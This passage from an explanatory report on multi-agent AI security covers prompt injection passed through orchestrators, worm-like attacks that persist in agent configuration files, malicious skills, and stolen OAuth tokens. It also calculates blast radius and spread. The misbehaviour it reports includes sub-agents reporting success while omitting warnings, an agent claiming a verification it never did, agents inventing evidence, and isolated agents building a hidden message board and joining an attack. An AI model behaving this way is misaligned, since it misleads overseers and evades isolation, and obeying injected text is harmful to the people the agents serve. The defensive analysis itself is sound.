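The researchers also gave three of the models a tool whose only function was to check whether another computer was reachable. Attacks through users and documents still worked, because the models passed the tool an address with extra commands attached. When the request came from another agent, all three models passed on only the address, so the attack failed. It succeeded again when the researchers used a tool whose options could start other programs. A narrow tool therefore protects the company only when the tool cannot perform the harmful action. The payments agent's tool approves payments of up to 10,000 euros, so that limit would not block the 9,800 euro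 payment the thief wants.

### Reports passed up to an orchestrator

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) studied the other direction. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. A user asked the system to open a web page or a file. The page or file included a fake error message claiming that the system had to take another step to read the content, and that step ran the attacker's code.

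The sub-agent that opened the file reported the error, as it should. The orchestrator, whose job includes working around errors, then told another agent to run the code. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem. The sub-agent passed on the attacker's request in what looked like its own status report, and the orchestrator relies on such reports to choose the next step.

Averaged over the models, a malicious web page got its code to run in 45 to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework. Older kinds of prompt injection, which simply planted commands in the content, worked in at most 1% of attempts on the same systems. When a user directly asked for the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the request arrived through a web page and a sub-agent's report, it ran the code in 58 to 90% of attempts.

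Some of the attacks succeeded even after an agent had refused to help or had recognised the code as malicious. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write a malicious program. The file-browsing agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. The orchestrator then told it to run the code, and it did.

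An orchestrator can easily mistake a refusal for an ordinary failure. The task is left unfinished whether a sub-agent is unable to open a file or refuses to, and an orchestrator that handles failures well will try another agent. In Ana's company, if the records agent refuses to change the supplier's account number, the orchestrator might ask it to create a new supplier entry with that number instead, which looks like a different and harmless request. To prevent this, a refusal on security grounds would have to stop the whole task, and a program outside the orchestrator's model would have to enforce the stop.

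Triedman and colleagues report these refusals as individual cases, without counting how often they happened. They also describe a run with no attack, in which the system finished reading the harmless file the user had named, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

### What a signed message proves

Agents can sign the messages they send each other, just as they can sign requests to a service. The recipient's program checks the signature before the text reaches the model. If the signature is valid, the message came from the holder of the key and nobody altered it.

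Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report an impressive result for signed messages. They built a system to analyse financial documents, with an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They defined 14 types of attack, wrote 50 attempts for each, and ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role, and for each type they reported the highest success rate among the three models.

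The attacks fall into four groups according to how the malicious text arrives: from a user, from the output of a tool, in a message from another agent, or by interfering with how the orchestrator assigns and combines work. Paul and Nandy first measured the system with nothing but written instructions telling the agents to reject unauthorised requests. They then added four defences, separately and together:

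| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Content checks at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

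Signing and the content checks together added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow with 15 messages between agents. Limiting the tools blocked every direct attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, although some attacks still succeeded overall.

The drop from 31% to 2.8% for signed messages is hard to accept as it stands. The attacks it covers include response poisoning, which Paul and Nandy define as a compromised agent putting instructions into its own output. They argue that signing stops this because injected instructions can't forge a signature, but the attacker doesn't need to forge one. When the mail agent's model repeats the thief's instruction in a report, the mail agent's program signs the report as usual, and the orchestrator's program finds a valid signature.

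The reported average for this group is also hard to reconcile with Paul and Nandy's claim that signing prevents three of its four attack types. In the fourth, which succeeded 28% of the time, an agent sends so much text that it pushes the standing instructions out of the recipient's context. Signing shouldn't prevent this, because a long message is as easy to sign as a short one. If signing had stopped the other three types completely and had no effect on this one, the group average would be 28% divided by four, or 7%, which is more than twice the reported figure.

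The result for content checks is just as odd. These checks inspect every message entering or leaving an agent for instructions and limit its length, yet the success rate of attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%. The defence that ignores message content nearly eliminated these attacks.

The researchers may have inserted the bad messages into the channel from outside, where they would have had no signature. The test would then show that signing blocks forged messages, which is useful but much less than the paper claims. The provenance record may instead explain the result. This record is attached to each message and lists the agent that started it, the task, and everyone who has contributed since. An agent could reject a message because of an entry in that list. Paul and Nandy don't report the record's effect separately from the signature's.

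*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) makes a more realistic assumption about what a compromised agent can still do when messages are signed. The agent can't forge messages from other agents or alter their connections, but it can send any message in its own name, ignore a task or delay it. Every attack on Ana's company in the table of four messages fits within those limits.

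Signing is still useful because, without it, an attacker who gets onto the company's network or takes over the mail agent's program could send the payments agent a request in the orchestrator's name. Signatures also help an investigator establish who sent what. A provenance record can do more if software outside the model uses it. If the record shows that the new account number came from an outside email, a rule could block the payment until Ana has checked the number. Data-flow controls work on this principle. However, the record has to follow the account number through every summary the agents' models write.

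Paul and Nandy's experiment used models that were about two years old at publication, and it fixed the 50 attempts for each attack type in advance. A real attacker can revise a failed attempt after seeing the defence. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted this way succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

Telling agents to distrust one another can hinder legitimate work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work which found that defences against the spread of malicious instructions can also make agents worse at working together. If Ana's payments agent rejected every request from the orchestrator, it would block malicious requests but also leave legitimate invoices unpaid.

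### A live network of more than 100 agents

The experiments so far used small systems built for testing, but Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been running for weeks. Each agent represented a person and had that person's private data. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send each other messages, trade goods and vote on one another's posts.

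In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message, framed as a game in which the recipient should disclose some of its owner's private data and pass the message on. Without further action from the researchers, the message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed data and chose the next recipient. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. The agents' owners would also have paid for the more than 100 model calls this used.

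A compromise that spreads through messages between agents behaves like a computer worm, but the message itself spreads it and no agent's code changes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes worms built by other researchers that write themselves into an agent's configuration and survive a restart. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an infection can also start with another organisation's agent, in which case the company receiving it can't see or control the route it took.

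Microsoft's researchers also created false agreement among agents. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names and had each contact a victim about the same invented audit. Each account told the victim that the other two could confirm the audit. Many agents checked with the other accounts and then complied. One named five contacts and summarized its private conversations with them, and another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, although the logs contained no sign of it.

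In another test, an attacker persuaded one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. Forty-two agents left 299 comments on the post, and some of them invented further evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and got more downvotes than upvotes. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they got their information from the same place. If the records agent had already saved the thief's account number, for example, it would agree with the mail agent when Ana's orchestrator asked both whether the new number was right.

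In the most instructive test for message signing, the researchers, playing the attacker, asked one agent to act as a welcoming partner for another and report back what it learned. The relay agent wrote its own friendly message with a list of questions instead of forwarding the request. Over five messages, the other agent disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and a disability accommodation, and the relay agent passed all of it to the attacker. After the first step, nothing in the conversation pointed to the attacker. If the agents had signed their messages, the relay agent's signature would have been valid, because it was a real colleague and had written the messages itself.

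Some agents resisted. One told the three false auditors that "a chorus is not a credential". A few agents began posting security warnings without being specifically instructed to, and one wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later used the statement's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the false accusation spread the same way, through agents adopting what other agents posted. An attacker could presumably use a popular post to teach worse habits.

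Microsoft Research does not break down the results by model or report what share of agents resisted, so it is unclear whether the GPT-5 agents did better than the GPT-4o agents. The researchers recommend training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input. They also suggest limiting how far and how fast a message can travel, and recording which agent sent what to whom.

### Whether newer models refuse more

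Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. All four studies used GPT-4o, and the newest models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested date from mid-2025. Newer models seem to resist crude attacks. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, five of six models, including the GPT-5 family, followed an ordinary planted command in 0 to 2% of attempts. But when the researchers wrote the text to sound like the model's own reasoning, all six followed it in 56 to 70% of attempts. The models had apparently learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text came from.

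*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on multi-agent systems with more recent models. The researchers tested eight orchestrators, a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each orchestrator could consult four sub-agents. One had a risky goal, such as running a malicious add-on, while the other three worked for the user and could contradict the risky one. Over 27,826 valid runs, the researchers recorded which sub-agent's answer the orchestrator acted on and whether harm followed.

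When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases on average. Even when it had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. For the four families under OpenCode, one of the three programs that Mao and colleagues used to run the agents, the results were:

| Stronger and weaker model | Harm score, higher is worse | Acted on the risky answer despite a contradiction |
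|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | 20.5 and 27.6 | 48.6% and 75.1% |
| Kimi K3 and K2.6 | 12.6 and 13.6 | 92.0% and 100% |
| GLM-5.2 and 4.7 | 17.9 and 34.3 | 77.0% and 86.1% |
| MiniMax M3 and M2.5 | 17.6 and 31.3 | 77.7% and 76.0% |

The stronger model caused less harm in every family and in the four comparisons under the other two programs. It was not reliably better at dropping an answer that another agent had contradicted, doing better in five of the eight comparisons and worse in three. Kimi K3 had the lowest harm score in the table but still sided with the risky agent in 92% of the contradicted cases. The rates for individual systems are probably rough, because only 760 runs ended with the risky agent still in charge after a contradiction. The scoring was done by a language model, which agreed reasonably well with experts on a sample of 96 runs.

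So better models help, but a company can't count on them to refuse. Triedman and colleagues even found that a GPT-4o orchestrator completed data thefts more often than a GPT-4o mini one, probably because GPT-4o was better at carrying out multi-step attacks.

Mao and colleagues also changed the labels that identified each sub-agent's model to the orchestrator, without changing the models themselves. When they reversed the labels for which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky answer nearly three times as often. Signed identities would prevent false labels, but an orchestrator could still give too much weight to a true one, such as the name of an agent that has always been reliable.

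Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding these identity labels from the orchestrator helped most consistently. Verifying an answer before acting on it helped only when the program running the agents returned enough evidence to check. Ana's company can still authenticate every agent if it leaves the names out of the text that the orchestrator's model reads but keeps them in its credential checks and logs, where software uses them to decide what each agent may do.

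## How a compromise spreads through credentials, memory and shared components

An attack that spreads through messages has to get past a model at every step, and some models refuse to act on it. An attacker can avoid much of that work by copying the tokens an agent holds, changing a file it loads at startup, or tampering with a component that many agents use. Each of these needs its own remedy, because revoking a token doesn't clean an altered file, and cleaning the file doesn't remove the component that altered it.

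The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, covers all three routes in its 2026 top ten for agentic applications. Stolen credentials belong under "Identity and Privilege Abuse", altered notes and settings under "Memory and Context Poisoning", and tampered components under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". An incident can easily fall under two of these headings.

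### The tokens that Drift held

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors, and runs it for many customers at once. Drift also connects to customers' own systems, most often Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Customers approved this access through OAuth, and Drift stored the resulting tokens.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets. From there the attacker reached the Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment where Drift ran and took customers' tokens.

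| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker explores Salesloft's GitHub account and the Drift environment |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses Drift's tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts through Drift's email integration |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
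| 28 August | Google confirms the email thefts and revokes those tokens too |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, and restores it on 16 September |

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence team, dates the thefts and describes how the attacker copied large volumes of support cases, account records and user details, then searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. None of the published accounts mentions prompt injection. Salesforce returned the data because the attacker presented valid tokens for an application that Salesforce customers had approved.

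The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number is probably closer to 700, since many companies never disclose such incidents and Cloudflare, one of the victims, also refers to hundreds.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published the most detailed account from a victim. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking how much data they could extract. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, which Cloudflare later reconstructed from the remaining logs. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, three days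 after the revocation and six days after the theft.

Customers sometimes paste keys into support tickets. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Such keys could have let the theft spread from Drift through Cloudflare's records to Cloudflare's customers, even if those customers had never heard of Drift.

According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), the revocation on 20 August ended the attacker's access to Salesforce through Drift. It did not secure Drift's other connections. Salesloft at first wrongly told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident had not affected them. Elastic, a software company, found no effect on its Salesforce data but discovered that Drift's email integration had exposed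 one mailbox. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with static API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one product at a time. Any password the attacker found in a support ticket stayed valid until its owner changed it.

Salesloft also published the internet addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have refused the attacker's requests, which came from elsewhere. Proof-of-possession tokens would also have helped if Drift had kept the private keys where the attacker couldn't copy them.

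### Context.ai and Vercel

The April 2026 incident at Vercel, which hosts web applications for other companies, began in much the same way. Context.ai, a small AI company, offered an office suite whose agents could build documents and act in a user's other applications. The company held OAuth tokens to give the agents access to those applications.

In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai said that it had stopped an intrusion into its AWS environment in March and told one affected customer. In April, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the company closed the environment.

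Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings permitted. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker read environment variables, where customers store data such as database passwords and API keys. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker got only variables without that mark.

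The Vercel breach began like the Drift one. An attacker broke into an AI vendor's cloud environment, took tokens that customers had approved, and presented them to a service that accepted them. In the Drift case the attacker used many companies' tokens to do the same thing hundreds of times, while at Vercel the attacker used one employee's token to go steadily deeper into one company. Neither company explains how a token for an office suite led to control of an employee's whole account, which matters because a narrower approval might have prevented the takeover.

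The two cases also differ in who decided to trust the vendor. Cloudflare had chosen Drift and could find it on a list of connected applications. Ana's company could narrow every token its four agents use and still lose its mailbox because Ana once connected a free slide-making agent to her work account. Vercel says the compromise of the same application may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

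Stopping this spread took longer than stopping the intruder. Vercel told affected customers to replace their exposed keys immediately and warned that deleting a Vercel project wouldn't help, because a stolen database password would still work. Vercel declared its own work complete six months later, on 16 October.

### Notes and settings that outlast the session

When an agent finishes a session, its program normally discards the model's context. But most agents keep files, such as standing instructions, notes from earlier tasks and a list of scheduled jobs. The program loads some of these at the start of every session, whatever the task. If text from a malicious invoice gets into one of the files loaded every time, it can affect the agent long after the original task has ended.

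Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the resulting danger in three steps. Text from an attacker gets into a stored file, the program later puts the file into the model's context, and the model then takes a harmful action. Days can pass between these steps. Ordinary access control mostly prevents unauthorised writes, but here the agent was authorised to write its own notes. Zha and Wang argue that the later reading is the dangerous step, because it changes what the agent decides to do.

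Zha and Wang examined three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 places where an agent could store text that would later reach its own model. In 26 of them, the program inserted the text among the user's requests rather than the standing instructions. Agents followed text placed there more readily, although Zha and Wang report the difference only as "high" against "lower". This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where text comes from largely by how it reads. After a week in the notes file, the thief's sentence looks to the model like a request from Ana.

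In Ana's workflow, a stored note can do more harm than one bad payment. Suppose the thief gets the records agent to change a supplier's account number. The next genuine invoice might reverse the change, because the agent updates the record whenever an invoice differs from it. But if the agent also saves a note that the supplier has moved banks and that its older invoices show an outdated account, the next genuine invoice would appear to have the wrong number. The scheduled job on Friday night would load the same note while Ana is at home.

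An attacker can alter settings as well as notes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both since fixed. One let a software project's settings run commands when the agent started, before the user had said whether to trust the project. The other let those settings redirect the agent's traffic, including its authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. With the second flaw, an attacker could change one line in a file, steal a credential and continue the attack from another computer.

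Restarting an agent doesn't remove a stored instruction. In *AgentWorm*, a 2026 study of self-spreading attacks on agents, Zhang, Wei and colleagues planted text in agents' configuration files and restarted each agent five times. The text remained in all 90 trials because no agent questioned it. The agents acted on it after 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived. Replacing an agent's credentials wouldn't help either, because the agent would follow the same text with the new ones.

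Somebody has to find the altered file and restore a clean version. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring these files with checksums, short codes that change whenever a file does. Checksums work well for standing instructions, which should rarely change. They're much less useful for a notes file that the agent has good reason to rewrite every day. For those files, a company needs a record of where each note came from.

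### Skills, tools and gateways that many agents share

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that shows an agent how to do a task, such as extracting tables from PDF files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. Anyone can publish a skill, and the big marketplaces don't require a security review first.

In Ana's company, the finance, purchasing and legal departments might each install the same PDF skill. Whoever controls that skill can influence all three departments' agents, even though the agents never exchange a message. Checking signatures on messages between agents would not detect this. Li and colleagues point out that a user typically approves a skill once, after which it can use files and network connections without further prompts. Unless the agent runs in isolation, the skill's scripts have the same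 rights as the user.

Li and colleagues describe one such campaign, which the security research group Zenity Labs reported. Throughout July 2026, a malicious skill on the marketplace skills.sh collected cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and other secrets from developers' computers and automated build systems. It reached more than 1.7 million installations. This isn't a count of victims, because one build system can install the same skill many times, and Li and colleagues classify this campaign among those that artificially raise a skill's marketplace ranking.

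The hosting platforms removed the skill within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies survived in other code repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing and on the computers of people who had installed it. A skill is a set of files that users copy, and the format has no way to recall them. Each user therefore has to delete the skill, check whether it wrote anything into the agent's standing instructions, and replace every credential it could have read.

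Checking a skill before installing it gives limited protection because its behaviour can change afterwards. Some skills have the agent fetch further instructions from a website each time it does the task. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 142,836 published skills that found 17,822 of this kind, which together had 6.7 million installations. Most are presumably harmless today, but whoever controls one of the websites can make the skill harmful without changing any file that a reviewer has seen.

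Shared tools spread a compromise without any copying. If all three departments look up suppliers through one MCP server, an attacker who alters its answers reaches every agent that queries it. The company can correct the answers in one place, so a compromised tool is easier to clean up after than a compromised skill. But the agents may have saved some of the false answers in their notes, and repairing the server would not remove those.

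A gateway through which agents reach many tools concentrates the risk further, because it often holds the credentials for the services behind it. Dumbris recommends this arrangement because agents then don't need their own keys. That's a sensible trade for most companies, but it makes the gateway, like Drift, a single place where an attacker can collect access to all those services.

### AgentWorm

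Zhang and colleagues combined messages, stored files and skills in one attack. They tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent program with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The attack text gets an agent to copy it into the configuration file that OpenClaw loads at startup. The agent then carries out the attacker's instruction whenever it restarts, and passes the text on when it talks to other agents. The attack relates to three categories on OWASP's list, which are memory poisoning, the supply chain and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication".

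The experiment had 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three ways of reaching the next agent and three harmful instructions. A trial succeeded only if the text stayed in the file, the instruction ran after a restart and the agent included the text in a later reply to a harmless message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, but the rate varied by model from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5.

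| How the text reaches the next agent | Success across five models | Average chain length, out of five hops |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| A skill from the marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| A direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

The chains stopped at five hops because the researchers stopped them there. Direct messages did worst because each agent rephrased the text slightly, gradually turning a coordinator's order into a colleague's suggestion. Attackers may be able to avoid this weakening. Zha and Wang built a system that searches for wording that survives summarising, and they report spreading such text over three hops between different agent frameworks.

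Several features of the test helped the attack. The infected agent had three attempts of up to eight messages each, which raised DeepSeek V3.2's rate from 54% on the first attempt to 78%. The researchers put the skill packages on the test machines in advance, so the 82% may not account for agents that would have declined to install one. The chains seem to have used only MiniMax, the most compliant model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real chat channels contain other traffic and people who might notice a strange request. All five models date from before April 2026, and most of their makers have since released newer ones.

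Written warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best, across the four models in that test. Blocking the commands the attacker wanted to run reduced the rate to zero, but only by stopping the harmful instruction from running. The text still got into the configuration file in 75% of trials and the agents passed it on in 70%, so an agent would look healthy to its owner while infecting others.

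Sandboxing stopped all of it, because OpenClaw then runs the agent's tools in an isolated container and discards the container's files when the session ends. The change therefore never reaches the real configuration file, however the model responds. A sandboxed agent could presumably still pass on a malicious message before the session ends, so sandboxing is more certain to stop persistence than to stop every kind of spread.

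OpenClaw already includes the setting. Zhang and colleagues checked configuration files posted publicly on GitHub and found it enabled in none of 14 active deployments and none of 36 backup files. Fifty files are a small sample, and people who publish their configurations may be less careful than companies that don't. But in 29 of the 36 backups the owner had turned on authentication, so most of these owners had given some thought to security. Authentication controls who may connect to the agent and does nothing about harmful text that arrives through a legitimate connection.

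The problem affects more than one program. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, which a different team wrote, against 91% for the comparable attack on OpenClaw. Hermes has a scanner that blocked the original text every time, but the researchers got past it by rewording the text.

### How fast it would spread

To estimate what a real outbreak would look like, Zhang and colleagues use a model from the study of infectious diseases. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts a number of peers, k, and infects each with probability s. Owners clean up a share c of the infected agents, which can then catch the infection again. With I infected agents out of N, the next cycle has:

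```
I_next = I + k × s × I × (1 − I/N) − c × I
```

The formula includes the term in brackets, the share of agents still healthy, because infecting an agent twice changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues assume that N is 40,000, k is 5, and owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle.

With Kimi, the most resistant model, s is 0.40, so one infected agent infects two others in a cycle. After cleanup, an average of 2.95 agents are infected after one cycle, about 220 after five, and most of the population after ten. With MiniMax, the number of infected agents grows about 5.15 times each cycle and reaches roughly 3,600 after five cycles, or 9% of all agents. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that such a population would be almost completely infected within about five cycles, and in another that this takes seven or eight, which is the figure the rule supports.

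The outbreak levels off when new infections equal cleanups. Setting them equal gives an infected share of 1 − c/(k × s), which for Kimi is 1 − 0.05/2, or 97.5%. The published levels are lower, and much lower when owners clean up half of the infected agents in every cycle:

| Calculation, from Kimi to MiniMax | 5% cleaned up per cycle | 50% cleaned up per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The rule above | 97.5 to 99% | 75 to 88% |
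| Published by Zhang and colleagues | 95 to 97% | 37 to 58% |
| Counting each newly infected agent once | About 95% | 34 to 66% |

The rule overstates the spread because it counts an agent twice if two infected peers reach it in the same cycle. For MiniMax, it gives 57,000 infected agents by cycle seven, although there are only 40,000 agents. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by converting both rates to continuous ones, ln(1 + k × s) for infection and −ln(1 − c) for cleanup. For Kimi with half cleaned up, that gives 1 − 0.69/1.10, or 37%, which matches the figure they report.

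An exact count per cycle gives a level of 34 to 48% if cleanup can catch an agent in the same cycle in which it becomes infected, and 60 to 66% if cleanup reaches it only in the next cycle. The published figures are therefore reasonable, but the 37% shouldn't be relied on heavily. The result for occasional cleanup is more reliable, since every method gives about 95% or more.

In the published version, cleanup alone would end the outbreak only if owners caught more than 67% of infected agents per cycle with Kimi, or 81% with MiniMax. Whether that is feasible depends on the length of a cycle, which the model does not specify. Cleaning up two-thirds of infected agents would be hard work if a cycle lasted a month, and would require automatic detection if it lasted a minute.

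The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to contact every other. That may be tolerable for thousands of personal agents in public chat groups, but it doesn't fit companies. Ana's sub-agents talk only to the orchestrator. If the mail agent became infected and every attempt succeeded, the infection would reach the orchestrator in one cycle and the other two sub-agents in the next, and then there would be no agents left to infect. The formula would keep predicting new infections among agents that hers never contact.

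The formula can also underestimate how fast an infection spreads. If 100 agents across a company never contact one another but all use one helpdesk agent, the average agent has about two contacts. With uniform contact and every attempt succeeding, an infection starting from one agent can at most triple each cycle, so it needs at least five cycles to reach everyone. Through the helpdesk agent it needs two. A poisoned skill spreads without contact between agents, at a speed that depends on how many agents install or update it in a day. Many companies also run the same model everywhere, so an attack text that works on one agent will probably work on most of the others, but the formula treats each attempt's success as independent. The actual list of which agents, tools and skills connect to which others is a much better starting point for a company than an average number of contacts.

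## Calculating how far one compromised agent can reach

Ana's company has only four agents, so a map of their connections fits on a page. The map needs two kinds of edge. A permission edge connects an agent to a system it can use with its own credentials. An influence edge connects an agent to another agent whose actions it can affect, for instance by sending it a report.

```
Permission edges
  mail agent      ->  invoice mailbox (read)
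  records agent   ->  supplier records (read, edit)
  payments agent  ->  payment system (approve up to 10,000 EUR)

Influence edges
  mail agent      <->  orchestrator
  records agent   <->  orchestrator
  payments agent  <->  orchestrator
```

The influence edges between the orchestrator and its sub-agents go both ways because the orchestrator sends tasks and the sub-agents return results. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats any two agents that can communicate as able to influence each other, since a returned file or message can carry injected text even when delegation goes only one way.

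An agent's reach by credential is everything its own permission edges lead to. Its reach by influence is what it can get other agents to do, which is at most the combined permissions of every agent it can reach along influence edges. The mail agent can influence the orchestrator in one step and the records and payments agents in two.

| Compromised agent | Reach by credential | Reach by influence | Edges to the payment system |
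|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Read invoices | Edit supplier records, approve payments | 3 |
| Records agent | Read and edit supplier records | Read invoices, approve payments | 3 |
| Payments agent | Approve payments | Read invoices, edit supplier records | 1 |
| Orchestrator | None directly | All of the above | 2 |

The two columns add up to the same total for every agent. The mail agent can only read, but an attacker who controls it may be able to do everything that any of Ana's agents can do. It is also the only one of the four that reads messages from strangers. The orchestrator's row depends on the kind of compromise. Injected text can only make it send requests, but an attacker who alters its code could also try to exchange the broad token from Ana's login for other tokens.

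### Edges that are missing from the map

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, so Parisel also draws an edge wherever one agent can write to a place that another can read. In Ana's company, the payment system takes the supplier's account number from the supplier records. The records agent can therefore redirect a payment without contacting the payments agent.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example from July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all held credentials for a shared package repository and used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them then joined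 an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A map of the intended message channels would have shown no edges between these agents.

An edge on the map also doesn't mean that every attack will cross it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one agent reviews a task before another carries it out. They first replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged approvals, and every unsafe action went through. They then kept the original reviewer and planted a false approval in a document whose summary it read. No unsafe action went through, but the planted approval also led the reviewer to reject 59% of the legitimate tasks.

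The researchers then added a check to the forged-approval test that compared each action with a separate policy. The reviewer was still compromised in every trial, but the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 100% to 0%. The map therefore shows the worst case, and an independent check can remove an edge from it.

### Loss in euros

Reaching the payment system could cost the company 980 euros or a million. A simple formula gives the upper limit:

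```
loss  ≤  limit per action × actions per minute × minutes until access ends
         and never more than the total cap, if there is one
```

Nobody in the workflow may approve a payment above 10,000 euros. Suppose a thief steals the payments agent's token as soon as the server issues it. The token lasts 60 minutes, and the thief makes two payments a minute. The company can still lose up to 10,000 × 2 × 60, or 1.2 million euros.

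| Change | Calculation | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 × 2 × 60 | 1,200,000 euros |
| The token lasts 5 minutes | 10,000 × 2 × 5 | 100,000 euros |
| The limit per payment is 1,000 euros | 1,000 × 2 × 60 | 120,000 euros |
| The task has a total cap of 50,000 euros | The cap applies | 50,000 euros |
| The token works once | 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 euros |
| The token works once, for an exact payment of 980 euros | 980 × 1 | 980 euros |

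A shorter token lifetime or a lower limit per payment reduces only one factor in the possible loss, and a thief can make up for it by making payments faster. At 20 payments a minute, the five-minute token allows a loss of a million euros. The total cap works at any speed, because the thief has to stop after taking 50,000 euros. But the company can't set the cap below the value of the week's genuine invoices. If those come to 50,000 euros, the thief can still take that much. The genuine payments would then fail, so somebody would at least notice.

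A single-use token gives the smallest figure only if the attacker can't get another one. Someone who has only copied the token can't, but an attacker who steers the payments agent can have it request a new token for every payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as what one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorisation decision. By that definition, a single-use token limits the radius to one payment. But if the server approves every request automatically, that decision offers little protection, and the loss again depends on speed and time.

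#### How long access lasts

A stolen token stops working when it expires, but an attacker who steers the agent keeps access until somebody notices and cuts it off. If Ana's scheduled job starts at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, the formula gives 72 million euros, which is presumably more than the company has in the bank.

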